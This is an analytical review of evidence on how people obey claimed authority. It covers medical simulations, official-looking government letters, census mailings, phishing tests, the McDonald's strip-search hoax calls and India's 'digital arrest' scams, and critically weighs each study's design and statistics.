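People do not always refuse an order they know is wrong. Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013), in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, report a simulation in which a supervisor told trainee anaesthetists to give blood to a patient who had refused transfusions under any circumstances, for religious reasons. Most complied, and most did not question the order even when the researchers had set up a less hierarchical team beforehand. The trainees needed no special knowledge to see the objection, because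 the patient had stated it. But they may have had their own reason to comply, since withholding blood could have meant watching the patient die, so the result probably overstates how far they deferred to the supervisor.

Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021), in *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, measured whether students would speak up to a senior. An actor playing a senior anaesthetist repeatedly failed to get a breathing tube into a mannequin while 59 students, training as paramedics or respiratory therapists, took turns to assist. Thirty-eight of them (64%) directly challenged him. Students with more to think about did so more often, which the researchers had not expected. The exact percentage does not mean much, because the actors were sometimes dismissive when they should have been authoritative and all the students came from one institution. The study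 also does not give a compliance rate, because the 21 students who did not challenge him had not carried out a wrong order.

*Facing hierarchy* describes an obstetric simulation in which another trainee, whom the participants knew, played a senior doctor who supported a wrong decision. Participants still felt the difference in rank. One said they hadn't challenged her because "she's a staff" and they were in training, though they knew she had no real power as a senior doctor. This could show that a role affects people even when they know it is pretend, or just that people in a simulation play along, which would be a problem for all of these studies. Participants may follow an order because they think the scenario requires it, or be more careful than usual because someone is assessing them.

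### Who is calling, and whether the dose is right

The participants in the simulations had no reason to doubt that the senior doctor was a doctor, so they only had to decide whether to follow him. Hofling's nurses had to judge both who the caller was and whether his order was safe. A 50% compliance rate with a known senior is therefore weak evidence of how many people would obey an unverified caller. A real senior doctor can also damage a trainee's career, so trainees obey partly because he has real power over them.

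A nurse who rings back through the hospital switchboard will catch an impostor, but will be falsely reassured if a real doctor has ordered the wrong dose. Checking the dose will catch the wrong order in either case. Wrong orders from real doctors are surely much more common than calls from impostors, so a ward with time for only one check should usually check the dose.

*A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* found that nurses typically checked doctors' orders, often in pairs, because they feared legal trouble and damage to their standing if something went wrong. For Hofling's nurses, the threat came from the doctor they might refuse, whereas these nurses were more afraid of making an error. But when busy wards left them short of time, they sometimes skipped the check and followed routine, so Dr Smith's claim to be in a desperate hurry would probably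 still work on some of them.

Having colleagues present is a less reliable safeguard against a wrong order than Rank and Jacobson's result suggests. All of Delaloye's participants worked in teams, and half of the teams still followed the order. Other people can also spread a mistake. *Experiences of pressure to conform in postgraduate medical education* recounts an experiment by Beran and colleagues in which most trainees put a needle into the wrong part of a simulated knee after seeing holes that others had apparently made there. In another experiment, most medical and nursing students reported wrong vital signs after hearing confederates give the same false values.

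A second nurse who hears "the doctor says 20 mg, is that all right?" may simply agree. It is probably safer to give the second nurse the box and ask what the maximum dose is before mentioning the doctor.

Practising what to say also seems to help staff. Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017), in *Challenging authority during an emergency*, compared trainee anaesthetists who had learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor's decision with others who had received only general teamwork training. The first group did better in a simulated emergency. Both groups had some training, so the advantage can't come merely from attending a course. Many people who doubt an order may keep quiet because they cannot think of an acceptable way to object, and rehearsal gives them one.

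## Official-looking letters and titled e-mails

The recipient of a letter can read it twice or throw it away unopened, with nobody there waiting for an answer. The man who telephoned as Dr Smith could hurry the nurse along, but a letter writer has to rely on the letter's wording and appearance.

In three large American experiments, making government letters look more official raised the share of people who responded by only 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points. Researchers know much less about titles in e-mails. Employers' security tests suggest that signs of authority make people more likely to click on a link, but the tests compare too few messages to show by how much. The claim that diplomas on a wall make patients follow advice rests on one short anecdote.

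### Three plain letters and three colourful ones

*The Formality Effect* (Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues, 2023) reports three field experiments and three online studies with a total sample of 67,632. It defines a letter as formal in design if it has a standard black typeface and no pictures apart from a logo, and as formal in language if the writing is impersonal or complex.

In early 2017 a US city wanted to find out which firms on its register were local or owned by women or minorities, so that it could buy more from them. It sent 10,000 businesses either a formal or an informal letter asking them to register on a website. The formal letter was black and white, began "Dear Business Owner" and had about 260 words. The informal one was half as long, greeted the owner by name where possible, put a red box around the request and wished the reader good luck in the new year.

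Later that year a city offered residents a membership costing less than $5 a month that covered emergency ambulance rides. Some households got a black-and-white letter with a greeting, a subject line and a signature. Others got something closer to a flyer, with a picture and coloured graphics. The flyer was one paragraph shorter and had the most important information at the top.

In 2019 California's tax authority sent 20,000 low-income households information about a tax credit and invited them to visit its website. The information came in two versions with the same wording. The formal one looked like the authority's usual letters, and the informal one had colours, banners and large boxes.

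| Request | Sample | Informal letter | Formal letter | Gap, with 95% interval | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register a business | 10,000 | 7.3% | 9.2% | 1.9 points (0.8 to 2.9) | 25% |
| Join the ambulance scheme | 35,172 | 1.8% | 2.6% | 0.8 points (0.5 to 1.1) | 45% |
| Visit the tax website | 20,000 | 2.8% | 3.6% | 0.8 points (0.3 to 1.3) | 28% |

The formal letter did better each time, and none of the three results is likely to be due to chance. The relative gains make the effect sound bigger than it was. *The Formality Effect* (Kirkman, Larkin and colleagues, 2024), a summary for practitioners by most of the same researchers, lists "as much as 45%" among its main findings. That is eight more members for every thousand letters. The gain is still worthwhile for a city, since a plain letter should cost no more to print than a colourful one.

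By either measure, Bickman's guard had a far larger advantage over the civilian than the formal letters had over the informal ones. But the two comparisons are not equivalent, because the civilian had no sign of office, whereas the informal letters also came from a government. A fairer comparison with the letters would be between a guard in a pressed uniform and a guard in a crumpled one.

### What else differed between the letters

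The business experiment can't show that the official look caused the gain, because the formal letter was also twice as long and explained more about why the city was asking. That explanation may have given some owners a better reason to register. Linos and colleagues reply that earlier research suggests a shorter, simpler letter would work better. That makes the result surprising, but it doesn't separate the effect of the look from that of the extra information.

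The ambulance experiment has a different weakness, which is that the formal letter was new to the households. The flyer was the city's standard mailing, and the sample contained only households that had not joined, so many of them had presumably ignored it before. Almost any new letter might have done better. A third group got the flyer with an added sentence about how many residents had joined, but this version would have looked nearly as familiar, and Linos and colleagues left it out of their analysis.

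The tax experiment is the cleanest because only the letters' design differed. Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues (2023), in *Supplemental Materials for The Formality Effect*, report 363 visits to the website from 10,000 formal letters and 284 from 10,000 informal ones. The 79 extra visits seem to have achieved very little, since none of the letters in the wider project, formal or informal, had a meaningful effect on how many people claimed the credit. A household could visit the website because of an official letter and then find that it didn't qualify or that claiming was too much trouble.

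It is also unclear how the three experiments were chosen for the paper. The researchers registered a plan in advance for the tax experiment, but they list none for the two city experiments, which an advisory organisation called the Behavioural Insights Team ran to improve city services. Organisations of this kind test many letters. If the researchers noticed the pattern afterwards and then collected examples of it, the true average effect is probably smaller than the table suggests. This is less of a concern for the tax experiment, but that is also the only one of the three in which people did no more than click.

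### Predictions

Linos and colleagues showed the three pairs of letters to academics, officials and other professionals and asked which letter in each pair had worked better. Of the 351 who finished the survey, 10.0% chose correctly for the business letters, 15.7% for the ambulance scheme and 10.8% for the tax credit. Guessing at random would have given about 50%. Only 3% of officials chose correctly for the business letters, compared with 13% of academics.

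The respondents' general views fitted these answers. Around nine in ten thought government letters work better with colour, pictures and a low reading level, and 73% preferred informal language.

The supplement also contains a second set of figures that includes people who gave up partway, in which about 30% appear to choose the formal letter. These figures are probably wrong, because they imply that the 121 people who did not finish preferred the formal tax letter by 107 to 14, while those who finished preferred the informal one by 313 to 38. Most likely, someone counted blank answers as votes for the formal letter.

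"Experts" is a slightly generous term for the respondents, who volunteered through social media and professional networks, and only about half of whom had experience of sending mass mailings. But these professionals got the direction of the effect wrong, whereas Bickman's students had only underestimated the guard's advantage. This may be partly because they saw the two letters side by side, where the colourful one stands out. A household gets only one letter, among bills and advertising, and may throw it away because it is colourful.

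### Credibility and importance

Linos and colleagues think people use formality as a shortcut for judging whether the sender is credible and whether the request is important. They tested this on people recruited online.

The researchers first checked with 688 participants that people recognise formality. A formal design raised a letter's overall formality rating by 0.41 standard deviations, formal language raised it by 0.24, and the two together raised it by 0.85. Design therefore seems to matter at least as much as wording, so a government could use formal design to make a letter look official while keeping its language readable.

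Researchers asked 584 people to imagine a letter from a government, a charity or a private company. They expected the government letter to be more formal, and thought it was more important to act on and more likely to bring consequences if they ignored it.

The most informative study showed each of 1,189 people one of the six real letters, all of which governments had sent. Only 52% of those who saw an informal letter thought a government had sent it. The share was 21 percentage points higher among those who saw a formal letter. On five-point scales, people also rated the formal letters as more credible (by 0.35), more important to act on (by 0.50) and less likely to be a scam (by 0.26). Their stated likelihood of acting was 0.66 higher. Comprehension was about the same for both kinds (95% and 94%).

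Mistakes about the sender could by themselves explain some of the field results. Suppose the only effect of an official look was to persuade another 21% of households that the tax letter was genuine. To match the actual number of visits, about 4.7% of households that believed the letter was genuine would have to visit the website, compared with about 0.9% of those that did not. This fivefold difference is possible if most people throw away whatever looks like advertising, but it is large enough that the formal letter probably also influenced people who would have recognised the sender either way.

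The formal look works partly by identifying the sender, which makes its effect more like ordinary caution than deference. A person who ignores a colourful letter about tax credits because it looks like a scam isn't defying the state. Once the letter looks genuine, they may respond because they think the state has a right to ask (legitimate power, in French and Raven's terms), because it probably knows what they are owed (expert power), or because they fear trouble (coercive power). The people who imagined a government letter expected consequences more often, but Linos and colleagues did not ask about consequences when they showed people the real letters, so fear remains a possible motive. They also concede that answers about credibility, importance and the rest were too closely related to show which mattered most.

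If people respond to formality only because they expect it from government, it should have less effect in letters from a charity. Some letters in the tax experiment came from other organisations, and the researchers report that formality had a statistically similar effect whoever the sender was. However, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. If the other groups were about the same size, the margin of error on the difference between two such effects would be around 0.7 points, nearly as large as the effect itself.

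Arispe Tejada and Marino Fages (2025), in *A Comment on "The formality effect"*, redid the analysis computationally and got the same main findings. This makes errors in the code or tables unlikely. There is still no new experiment, however, and a reanalysis can't correct any problems with the original letters.

They also split the results by age, education and gender. The main results mostly held in each group. However, men were less likely than women to see the formal letters as formal, yet formality produced a larger increase in men's stated likelihood of acting. If people act because they notice the formality, one would expect the opposite. Differences between subgroups are often noise, so this result is a reason to retest the mechanism but not yet to abandon it.

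### A genuine sender every time

Every letter in these experiments was backed by a real government. The researchers varied how official the letters looked but not their actual authority. This isolates the effect of appearance well, but it doesn't test false authority, so the results can't be used to estimate how well forged court papers would work. An impostor might gain more from an official look, because he has no credibility without it. He might also gain less, because a suspicious recipient can confirm a genuine letter by calling city hall, but not a forged one.

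The governments' real power was also mostly irrelevant to these letters. A city can do little to a firm that fails to describe itself as locally owned, and the ambulance scheme was an optional purchase. All three letters offered recipients a possible benefit. Colour and layout may matter less when a letter demands a fine, because the content gives people enough reason to pay attention.

All three experiments took place in the United States. Linos and colleagues point out that trust in government is low there, and suggest that formality may add little in a country where people believe any letter from the state.

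### The census in a yellow envelope

The US Census Bureau had tested a similar question two decades earlier, using a request backed by law. Don Dillman, a survey researcher who worked on those tests, describes them in a report to the bureau (Dillman (2014), in *Review of Proposed Materials for Improving response rates and Survey awareness*).

In the early 1990s the bureau tested 16 features of its mailings, and most made no difference. Printing the benefits of the census prominently, promising confidentiality more strongly and changing the form's color between blue and green had no effect. A reminder postcard raised the response rate by 5 to 8 percentage points. A notice on the envelope that a census form was inside and that the law required an answer raised it by 9 to 11 points, as much as any other feature tested.

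In 1996 the Census Bureau tried two forms designed like marketing, in bright yellow envelopes. A vertical form got a response rate 5 percentage points below the official form's, and one with the same shape and size as the official form got a rate 9 points below. *Cognitive and Motivational Properties of Three Proposed Decennial Census Forms* (Dillman, Jenkins and colleagues, 2006) reports interviews from 1996 about the competing designs. Dillman's explanation, based on such interviews, is that people did not expect the government to conduct a census this way and mistook the yellow mailings for advertising.

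That is close to what Linos and colleagues found, and the drop was much larger. But the yellow forms also differed from the official one in having the legal notice in reverse print, pale letters on a dark background, and Dillman thinks many people never saw it. If the notice adds about 10 points and half the recipients missed it, that would explain a drop of about 5 points, which is the whole loss for the vertical form. To explain the other yellow form's loss, nearly everyone would have had to miss it. So the hard-to-see notice could account for much of the drop, and it's impossible to say how much was due to the colour and style.

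Unlike the other signs in this section, such as a plain typeface that anyone can adopt, the notice describes a real legal duty, since American households must answer the census. The 9 to 11 points therefore measure the effect of a government telling people about power it already has. Fear may not be the only reason people respond. Some presumably answer because they think they ought to obey the law, and others because the legal requirement shows them that the envelope isn't advertising.

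In a survey of households in Washington State, enclosing $5 raised the share who answered online from 13% to 31%. Dillman suggests that the legal duty to respond may raise response rates for the bureau's own surveys as cash does for other organizations' surveys, but nobody tested the two against each other.

Some predictions in the census tests were also wrong. Focus groups advised the bureau against mentioning the law on the envelope and preferred the message that it "pays to be counted". Dillman attributes this advice to participants influencing each other and saying what seemed acceptable in company. He also recalls that officials had almost decided to use a yellow form for the 2000 census without any experiment.

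Dillman's own advice is not always based on experiments either. In the same report he criticises a letter for having no date, signature or named sender, because important letters in America don't look like that. This is plausible, and it fits his finding that personal letters raise household responses by a few points. But the city's impersonal formal letter to business owners worked better than one that greeted them by name. The two results need not conflict, because Dillman found no benefit from personal letters in surveys of special groups, which might include business owners.

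He also wanted the bureau to move its logo to the bottom of the envelope. But the *2014 ACS Evaluation Report* (2014) reports that people in a mail-sorting exercise were more likely to recognise and open envelopes with the Census Bureau's logo in the top left corner. The *Online Visual Testing Report* adds that the words "Your response is required by law" attracted the most attention. However, sorting envelopes for a researcher is not much like sorting one's own post, and people who look at a legal notice don't necessarily obey it. So after the focus groups, the bureau had good reason to want a test with real mail.

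### A professor, a colonel and a friend

An e-mail has no paper or envelope to inspect, and the sender can type any title at the bottom. In *Solicitation by E-mail and Solicitor's Status* (2002), Nicolas Guéguen and Céline Jacob reported that people complied more with an e-mailed request when it came from someone of higher status.

It would be unwise to rely on this result until an independent team replicates it. In 2017 Nick Brown and James Heathers, who check published research for statistical errors, made public a critique of ten of Guéguen's other articles, citing inconsistent numbers and implausibly large effects. In 2019 a journal retracted his article on high heels. These problems do not show that the e-mail data are wrong, but they lower confidence in them, and in Guéguen's experiment in which women smiled back at a man dressed as a firefighter.

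In 2004 the US Military Academy at West Point sent more than 500 cadets an e-mail about their grades from a fictitious colonel. About 80% followed the link in the message. With that many cadets, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way. Aaron Ferguson, who taught at the academy, describes the exercise in *Fostering E-Mail Security Awareness* (2005).

Ferguson sent every cadet the colonel's e-mail. Without a comparison group that got the message from a clerk or an unnamed sender, the exercise can't show how much the title mattered, and Hofling's telephone calls have the same gap. A cadet would want to know about a problem with his grades no matter who wrote to him. Cadets are also in the position of Voigt's soldiers rather than Bickman's pedestrians. A real colonel outranks them and can punish them, so following the link was ordinary obedience for a cadet who believed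 the e-mail.

Another university experiment shows that many people will comply with a message even when the sender claims no rank. In *Social Phishing* (2007), Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues sent students at Indiana University a message that seemed to come from a friend, and 349 of 487 (72%) fell for it. When the message seemed to come from a stranger with an address at the same university, 15 of 94 (16%) did. The difference is 56 percentage points, with an interval of about 47 to 64. This effect of referent power, or simply trust, was larger than that of most of the uniforms in the street experiments. These figures can't show whether a colonel's message is more effective than a friend's, because cadets and Indiana students differ in too many ways.

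### Sixty-two thousand employees and nine e-mails

Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to get people to click a link, open a file or give away a password. Many employers now send their staff harmless imitations and count the clicks. These simulations involve far more people than any street experiment, and the staff don't know which messages are tests.

*Exploring susceptibility to phishing in the workplace* (Williams, Hinds and Joinson, 2018) analysed responses to nine simulated phishing e-mails that an organisation sent to 62,000 employees over six weeks. The researchers rated each e-mail for signs of authority and urgency, and found that employees were more likely to click on e-mails that showed signs of authority.

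The number of employees makes this result look more certain than it is. Authority varied between messages, and there were only nine messages. They also differed in subject and appearance, either of which could have affected the clicks.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose five messages had signs of authority and four did not, and that click rates varied from message to message with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points for unrelated reasons. The standard error of the difference is then

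$$8 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{5} + \frac{1}{4}} \approx 5.4$$

With only nine messages, the multiplier for a 95% margin of error is about 2.4 instead of 1.96, so the margin is about 13 points either way. Testing another 62,000 employees with the same messages would barely reduce it. To measure the effect of authority, a researcher needs many more messages, or pairs of messages that are identical except for the sender's title.

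A newer study suggests that click rates vary widely for reasons unrelated to titles. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed about 19,500 employees of a San Diego health system through ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Both of the following messages were about official business, but fewer than 2% of employees clicked on a link in one about updating an e-mail password, compared with about 31% for one about the employer's holiday policy. Employees cared about their holidays, or had learned to distrust messages about passwords. A difference of nearly 30 percentage points would obscure any moderate effect of a title.

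Randomly assigning people to different appeals avoids some of these problems. In *Influence Techniques in Phishing Attacks*, Wright, Jensen and colleagues (2014) did this with more than 2,600 people and found that they were more vulnerable to messages that left them a high degree of choice. An order from a superior leaves little choice, so the finding counts against the idea that authority is always the most effective appeal. It doesn't contradict Williams and colleagues outright, because a message can display an official title and still only invite the reader to look at something.

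Even a well-measured click rate is weak evidence of whether people defer to authority. Clicking takes less effort than picking up a paper bag, and some people click to find out whether the message is genuine. Staff also have good reason to open what their employer sends. If an employee gets 400 real messages from management in a year and four simulated ones, 99% of the messages that appear to come from management really do. An employee who ignored them all would avoid phishing but would soon get into trouble at work. The sender of a fake message therefore benefits from the employer's real power.

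### Diplomas on the wall

A diploma also has to persuade by its look, but it certifies knowledge and gives no right to command. Robert Cialdini tells the best-known story about diplomas in *Harnessing the Science of Persuasion* (2001), an article for managers. He and some colleagues were consulting at a hospital where physiotherapists were frustrated that many stroke patients gave up their exercises as soon as they went home. Interviews showed that patients knew about their doctors' qualifications but very little about the physiotherapists'. The hospital hung the staff's diplomas, awards and certificates in the therapy rooms. Cialdini reports that exercise compliance rose by 34% and never dropped afterwards.

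The 34% figure is hard to interpret because the article doesn't give the compliance rate before or after. If half the patients had already been doing their exercises, a relative rise of 34% would take the rate to 67%, while a rise of 34 percentage points would take it to 84%. The number of patients also matters, since with about 63 in each period, a 95% confidence interval for the smaller rise would only just exclude zero.

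As far as Cialdini describes it, the study compared compliance before and after the change. The staff were by then paying more attention to the exercises and may have explained them more carefully. A hospital is also most likely to look for a solution when compliance is unusually low, and it tends to recover from such periods without help. The patients did the exercises at home, so the hospital presumably had to ask whether they had done them. A patient who has just been reminded that his physiotherapist is well qualified might be more embarrassed to admit that he has done nothing.

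It is still worth trying, because the diplomas were real. If patients did trust the physiotherapists more, they had previously underestimated competent people, whereas the mayor of Köpenick was fooled by an impostor. Forged diplomas would probably have the same effect on patients, though, since hardly anyone checks.

A clinic with ten therapy rooms could easily run a proper test without deceiving patients. It could hang diplomas in five of the rooms, swap which rooms have them every month for a year, and give patients a device that records their movement at home. If staff moved between rooms on a fixed rota, each physiotherapist would treat patients both with and without diplomas on display.

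## Impostors posing as police and officials

Criminal cases are the best evidence of what impostors can obtain by posing as authorities when the request is large, because no ethics committee would let a researcher in a police uniform take a stranger's savings.

Over about ten years, a man posing as a policeman on the telephone got American restaurant managers to strip-search their own staff. In 2024, people in India reported losing over 19 billion rupees to false policemen on video calls. These cases show that such impostors can succeed, but nobody knows how often they failed, so the share of people who comply is unknown. The impostors also threatened, hurried and isolated their victims, which makes it hard to tell how much the claim to be a policeman contributed.

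### The calls to restaurants

*McDonald's Corporation v. Ogborn* (Acree, 2009), a judgment of the Kentucky Court of Appeals, gives the fullest account. Between 1994 and 2004 an unknown caller phoned McDonald's and other fast-food restaurants, said he was a police officer, and got managers, employees and outsiders to carry out strip searches and sexual assaults. He succeeded more than thirty times at McDonald's alone.

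The usual total for the strip-search hoaxes is about 70, but sources differ on whether this counts calls or searches. CBS News' *Strip-Search Hoaxer* attributes the figure to a private investigator working for a restaurant chain, who had used lawsuits, newspapers and police to document about 70 hoax calls and thought there were more. WHAS11, a Kentucky television station, reports that detectives put the number of searches at 70 or more, in as many as 30 states. Either number is probably too low, because embarrassed restaurants often kept quiet and police forces didn't notice for years that their cases were connected.

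The caller made himself seem well informed by getting details from his victims. According to Deseret News' *Restaurant falls for strip search prank* (2003), he asked an employee at a restaurant in Salt Lake County to name and describe all the waitresses. He could then accuse one of them by name, as a policeman with a real complaint would. Hofling's team, by contrast, had planted the evidence for Dr Smith's story themselves.

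### Mount Washington, 9 April 2004

Shortly before 5 p.m., Donna Summers, an assistant manager at the McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, answered a call from a man who said he was a police officer investigating a stolen purse. He described the suspect, and Summers thought the description fitted Louise Ogborn, an 18-year-old employee. On his instructions, Summers told Ogborn that she could either be searched in the office or be arrested and taken to the police station. Ogborn agreed to be searched in the office, and Summers searched her and took away her clothes and phone. A second manager gave Ogborn an apron to cover herself and went back to work.

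The caller then wanted a man to watch her. Summers fetched a cook, Jason Bradley, who talked to the caller for several minutes, told Summers in strong language that this was unacceptable, and left. The caller next had Summers send for her fiancé, Walter Nix, who did not work there. Nix was largely alone with Ogborn for nearly two hours, and on the caller's instructions he humiliated and sexually assaulted her. After he left, Summers handed the phone to Tom Simms, a maintenance worker. It was past nine by the time he and several other employees decided that the call was a fraud.

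Ogborn objected throughout, and asked for her clothes and for permission to leave. Her submission is therefore poor evidence of the effect of the caller's claim to be a police officer. As Acree points out, she faced the real authority of her supervisors as well as the false authority of the police. She also thought the door was locked, and someone was always between her and it. The caller had gained command of people with real power over her, much as Voigt's uniform gained him command of ten armed soldiers. The actions of Summers and the three men are better evidence of the effect of false authority.

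### Who refused

The expert witnesses in the case attributed the hoaxes to a strong human instinct to obey perceived authority, but that explanation is incomplete, because two of the three men who took the phone refused. The managers also had a more ordinary reason to help, because McDonald's trained its staff to cooperate with the police.

Bradley refused to take part because of what the caller was asking for, but he took no further action, and the call went on for hours. Simms and his colleagues also concluded that the caller was not a policeman, which ended the call. A person who thinks a real officer is giving a bad order may feel able to walk away but not to stop him.

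Arriving late may have helped them. Summers had complied one step at a time, beginning with a plausible question about a theft, while Simms saw the result all at once. Newcomers ended other hoaxes too. At a pizza parlour in Idaho, a colleague walked in and confronted the caller, who hung up. A search at a Florida supermarket stopped when another manager came in for some keys.

Nix is the obvious exception, since he also came late. His fiancée had told him the caller was genuine, and he had hardly anyone else to talk to. He may also have had motives of his own and used a policeman's orders as an excuse. Field experimenters avoid this problem by asking people to do things that nobody particularly wants to do, such as giving away a dime.

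The gradual escalation also limits the comparison with Bickman's guard, who made only one request. If the caller had begun with his last instruction, Summers would almost certainly have hung up. The case shows what a caller can obtain through a series of requests over several hours, which may be far more than he could with any single order.

### What the courts decided

Nix went to prison. Summers lost her job and entered an Alford plea to a misdemeanour, which let her accept a conviction without admitting guilt. Investigators traced a phone card to a Florida prison guard, but a jury acquitted him on all counts in October 2006. WHAS11 reports that nobody had recorded the caller's voice or seen the man make the call. No court has established who the caller was, or that one man made all the calls.

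Opinions differed on how much blame the managers deserved. According to CBS News, police in Massachusetts treated the managers of four Wendy's restaurants as victims and did not charge them. A Burger King manager in Texas paid a $500 fine for forcing a woman to strip, and a jury in South Dakota acquitted a Hardee's assistant manager of kidnapping and rape.

In 2007 a civil jury ordered McDonald's to pay Ogborn about $6.1 million. It also awarded Summers $1.1 million because the company had not warned her. The appeal court upheld both verdicts but cut Summers's punitive damages from $1 million to $400,000. Ogborn later settled for $1.1 million while McDonald's was still appealing.

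McDonald's lawyers had known about the earlier hoaxes. In ABC News' *McDonald's Response*, the company said that it had given managers guidance and that its manual forbade searching staff or customers. The jury still found that the company had failed in its duty to train or warn managers. Acree accepts that a proper warning would have prevented further hoaxes from succeeding. If that is right, the managers' obedience depended heavily on not knowing about the hoax.

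Under Kentucky law, people do not have to check a policeman's claims on the spot. Acree cites a 1949 case in which a railway inspector who called himself a detective told a man accused of stealing golf clubs to get into a car. The court held that the man could reasonably take this as an officer's command and did not have to ask whether the inspector had the authority to give it. The rule protects people who submit to an impostor, but it does not excuse those who harm someone else on his orders.

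### "Digital arrest" in India

In a digital arrest, someone posing as a police officer or official tells the victim that he is under investigation and must stay on a video call. Scroll's *Indians lost Rs 22,845 crore to cyber fraud in 2024* reports that the impostors often wear uniforms on these calls, and some send forged warrants or court orders. According to Frank on Fraud's *Digital Arrest Scams Explained* (2026), the victim may stay under "arrest" for hours or days. Indian law has no such procedure, so even a real officer could not lawfully do this.

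Organised groups carry out much of this impersonation. An official told ThePrint that scam centres in Thailand, Cambodia and Myanmar have their own studios (*MHA data shows digital arrest scams are on a decline in India*). One team collects personal details, including identity and tax numbers, and another moves the money. A caller who already knows the victim's identity number sounds as if he has a police file open, so this knowledge probably works as a sign of authority alongside the uniform.

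ThePrint gives figures from the home ministry's cybercrime centre. The last column divides the losses by the number of cases.

| Year | Cases | Reported losses (billion rupees) | Average loss per case (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 39,925 | 0.91 | 23,000 |
| 2023 | 60,676 | 3.39 | 56,000 |
| 2024 | 123,672 | 19.18 | 155,000 |
| 2025 | 17,264 | 6.44 | 373,000 |

The 86% fall in cases in 2025 is hard to believe. Inc42's *Indians Lost INR 1,935 Cr To Digital Arrest Scams In 2024* reports that a minister told parliament in March 2025 of 17,718 cases in the first two months of that year, more than the table lists for the whole year. The ministry may have later narrowed its definition or moved complaints to other categories. In a question printed in India's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Rise in Instances of Cyber Arrest Scams* (2025), a member of parliament said the national crime records bureau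 kept no specific data on these frauds, so there may be no other count to check the figures against.

The fall in losses is more plausible. The minister put losses for January and February at 2.10 billion rupees. If the two sets of figures are comparable, that leaves 4.34 billion for the other ten months, or about 0.43 billion a month, compared with 1.6 billion a month in 2024. But a narrower definition would lower the losses too. The Free Press Journal's *Centre blocks 3,718 fraudulent apps, saves ₹11,158 crore from cyber fraud* gives figures up to June 2026, but they cover all online fraud, with over 3.28 million complaints, so they don't show whether digital arrests kept falling.

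The official who spoke to ThePrint gave much of the credit to public warnings sent by text message, shown in advertisements and played before phone calls connect. Some of the credit may belong to the government's blocking of more than 83,000 WhatsApp accounts by March 2025. The warnings could still have been effective, since a person who knows that digital arrest does not exist can dismiss the call without judging whether the uniform is genuine.

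### American officials and generated voices

In the United States, complaints to the FBI about people impersonating government officials rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Losses rose from $406 million to $798 million, mostly because there were more complaints. The average loss per complaint rose only slightly, from about $23,400 to $24,600. Some of the increase in complaints could come from more victims knowing where to complain.

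The FBI ranks government impersonation sixth among internet crimes by losses, far behind investment fraud at $8.6 billion. The category probably leaves out some fake officials. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes "recovery scams" in which invented law firms or officials offer to get back money that victims have already lost. Some of the fraudsters posed as staff of the FBI's complaint centre. These scams caused an estimated $1.4 billion in losses, enough to rank fourth, but the FBI's ranking does not list them, so the FBI presumably counts them under other headings.

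In its annual report, the FBI also warns of AI-generated voice messages impersonating senior US officials, which MeriTalk says criminals use to get into people's personal accounts. FEDagent's *Cyber Scams Impersonating U.S. Officials Nearly Double in 2025* adds that some are meant to extort money. More than 22,000 complaints in 2025 mentioned AI, with losses above $893 million, but these figures cover every kind of internet crime. Nobody can tell from them how many people a generated voice deceived, or whether a text message would have worked as well.

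A generated voice could be most useful against people who know the official and might otherwise notice that the caller sounds wrong, as Rank and Jacobson's nurses may have done. Most people don't know how a deputy secretary sounds, so any confident voice might convince them.

### Seventy successes out of how many calls?

None of these figures is a compliance rate, because calculating a rate requires knowing how many people refused. Suppose the restaurant caller succeeded exactly 70 times. His success rate would be 10% if he made 700 calls and 0.1% if he made 70,000, but newspapers would have reported the same 70 incidents in either case. A chain with 1,000 restaurants that each got one call would expect 100 incidents at the first rate and one at the second.

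The true number of calls is unknown, but 70,000 is probably too many for one man, since it would mean about 19 calls a day for ten years. In February 2004 the hoax reached four Wendy's restaurants near Boston, apparently all on one night. Four successes would take about 4,000 calls at a success rate of 0.1%, which nobody could make in a night, but about 40 calls at a rate of 10%. He may have been unusually lucky that night, so it is only weak evidence of his average success rate. Overlawyered, a legal blog, claims without giving a source that he would call dozens of restaurants before one believed him, which would be a success rate of perhaps 2% to 4%.

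Someone who doesn't mind failing can use a method that hardly ever works. If each call succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ calls is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each call has a 1% chance of success, a caller has a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred calls and a 95% chance in three hundred. The Mount Washington caller tried a second person within a single call, asking for another man after Bradley refused. Scam centres can try far more people, so they can cause large losses even if nearly everyone hangs up.

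Complaint figures also don't show what share of the people called by impostors comply. Most people who hang up on a police impostor presumably never report it, and some of those who do complain have lost nothing. A survey could estimate this rate by asking a random sample of households whether anyone claiming to be an official had called in the past year, and whether they did what the caller wanted. People who had paid might be ashamed to admit it, so the survey would probably underestimate the rate, but that would still be better than having no estimate.

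### The uniform and the threat

Even a record of every failed call would not show how the same call would have gone if the caller had not claimed to be a policeman. The restaurant caller sometimes succeeded by posing as a company official instead, but nobody has published success rates for the two roles.

A stranger's threat of arrest is frightening only if he seems able to carry it out, so the threat depends on his claim to be a police officer. This makes it impossible to neatly separate the effect of the claimed authority from the effect of the threat. Government Executive's *Scammers posing as federal officials drive complaints up* (2026) attributes the effectiveness of these frauds to both authority and urgency, and the statistics cannot be used to separate their effects.

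The victim of a digital arrest can pay without being convinced that the threat is real, just as a driver can brake for a metal policeman without being convinced that it is an officer. Suppose someone would give 5 million rupees to avoid arrest and disgrace, and the caller wants 373,000, the average loss in 2025. If paying would end the matter, it is worth it once the chance that the threat is real exceeds about 7.5%. A uniform and a forged warrant only have to make the threat seem that likely, so it could work even on a person who has no respect for the police.

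An employer could measure part of the effect of a claimed role without threatening anyone, much as companies test their staff with imitation phishing e-mails. A caller would ask branch managers for the names of the people on shift, claiming to be from the police, head office or a delivery firm, with the role chosen at random for each call. In half of the calls for each role, he would also say he was in a hurry. This would separate the effect of the role from that of urgency, but only for a very minor request.

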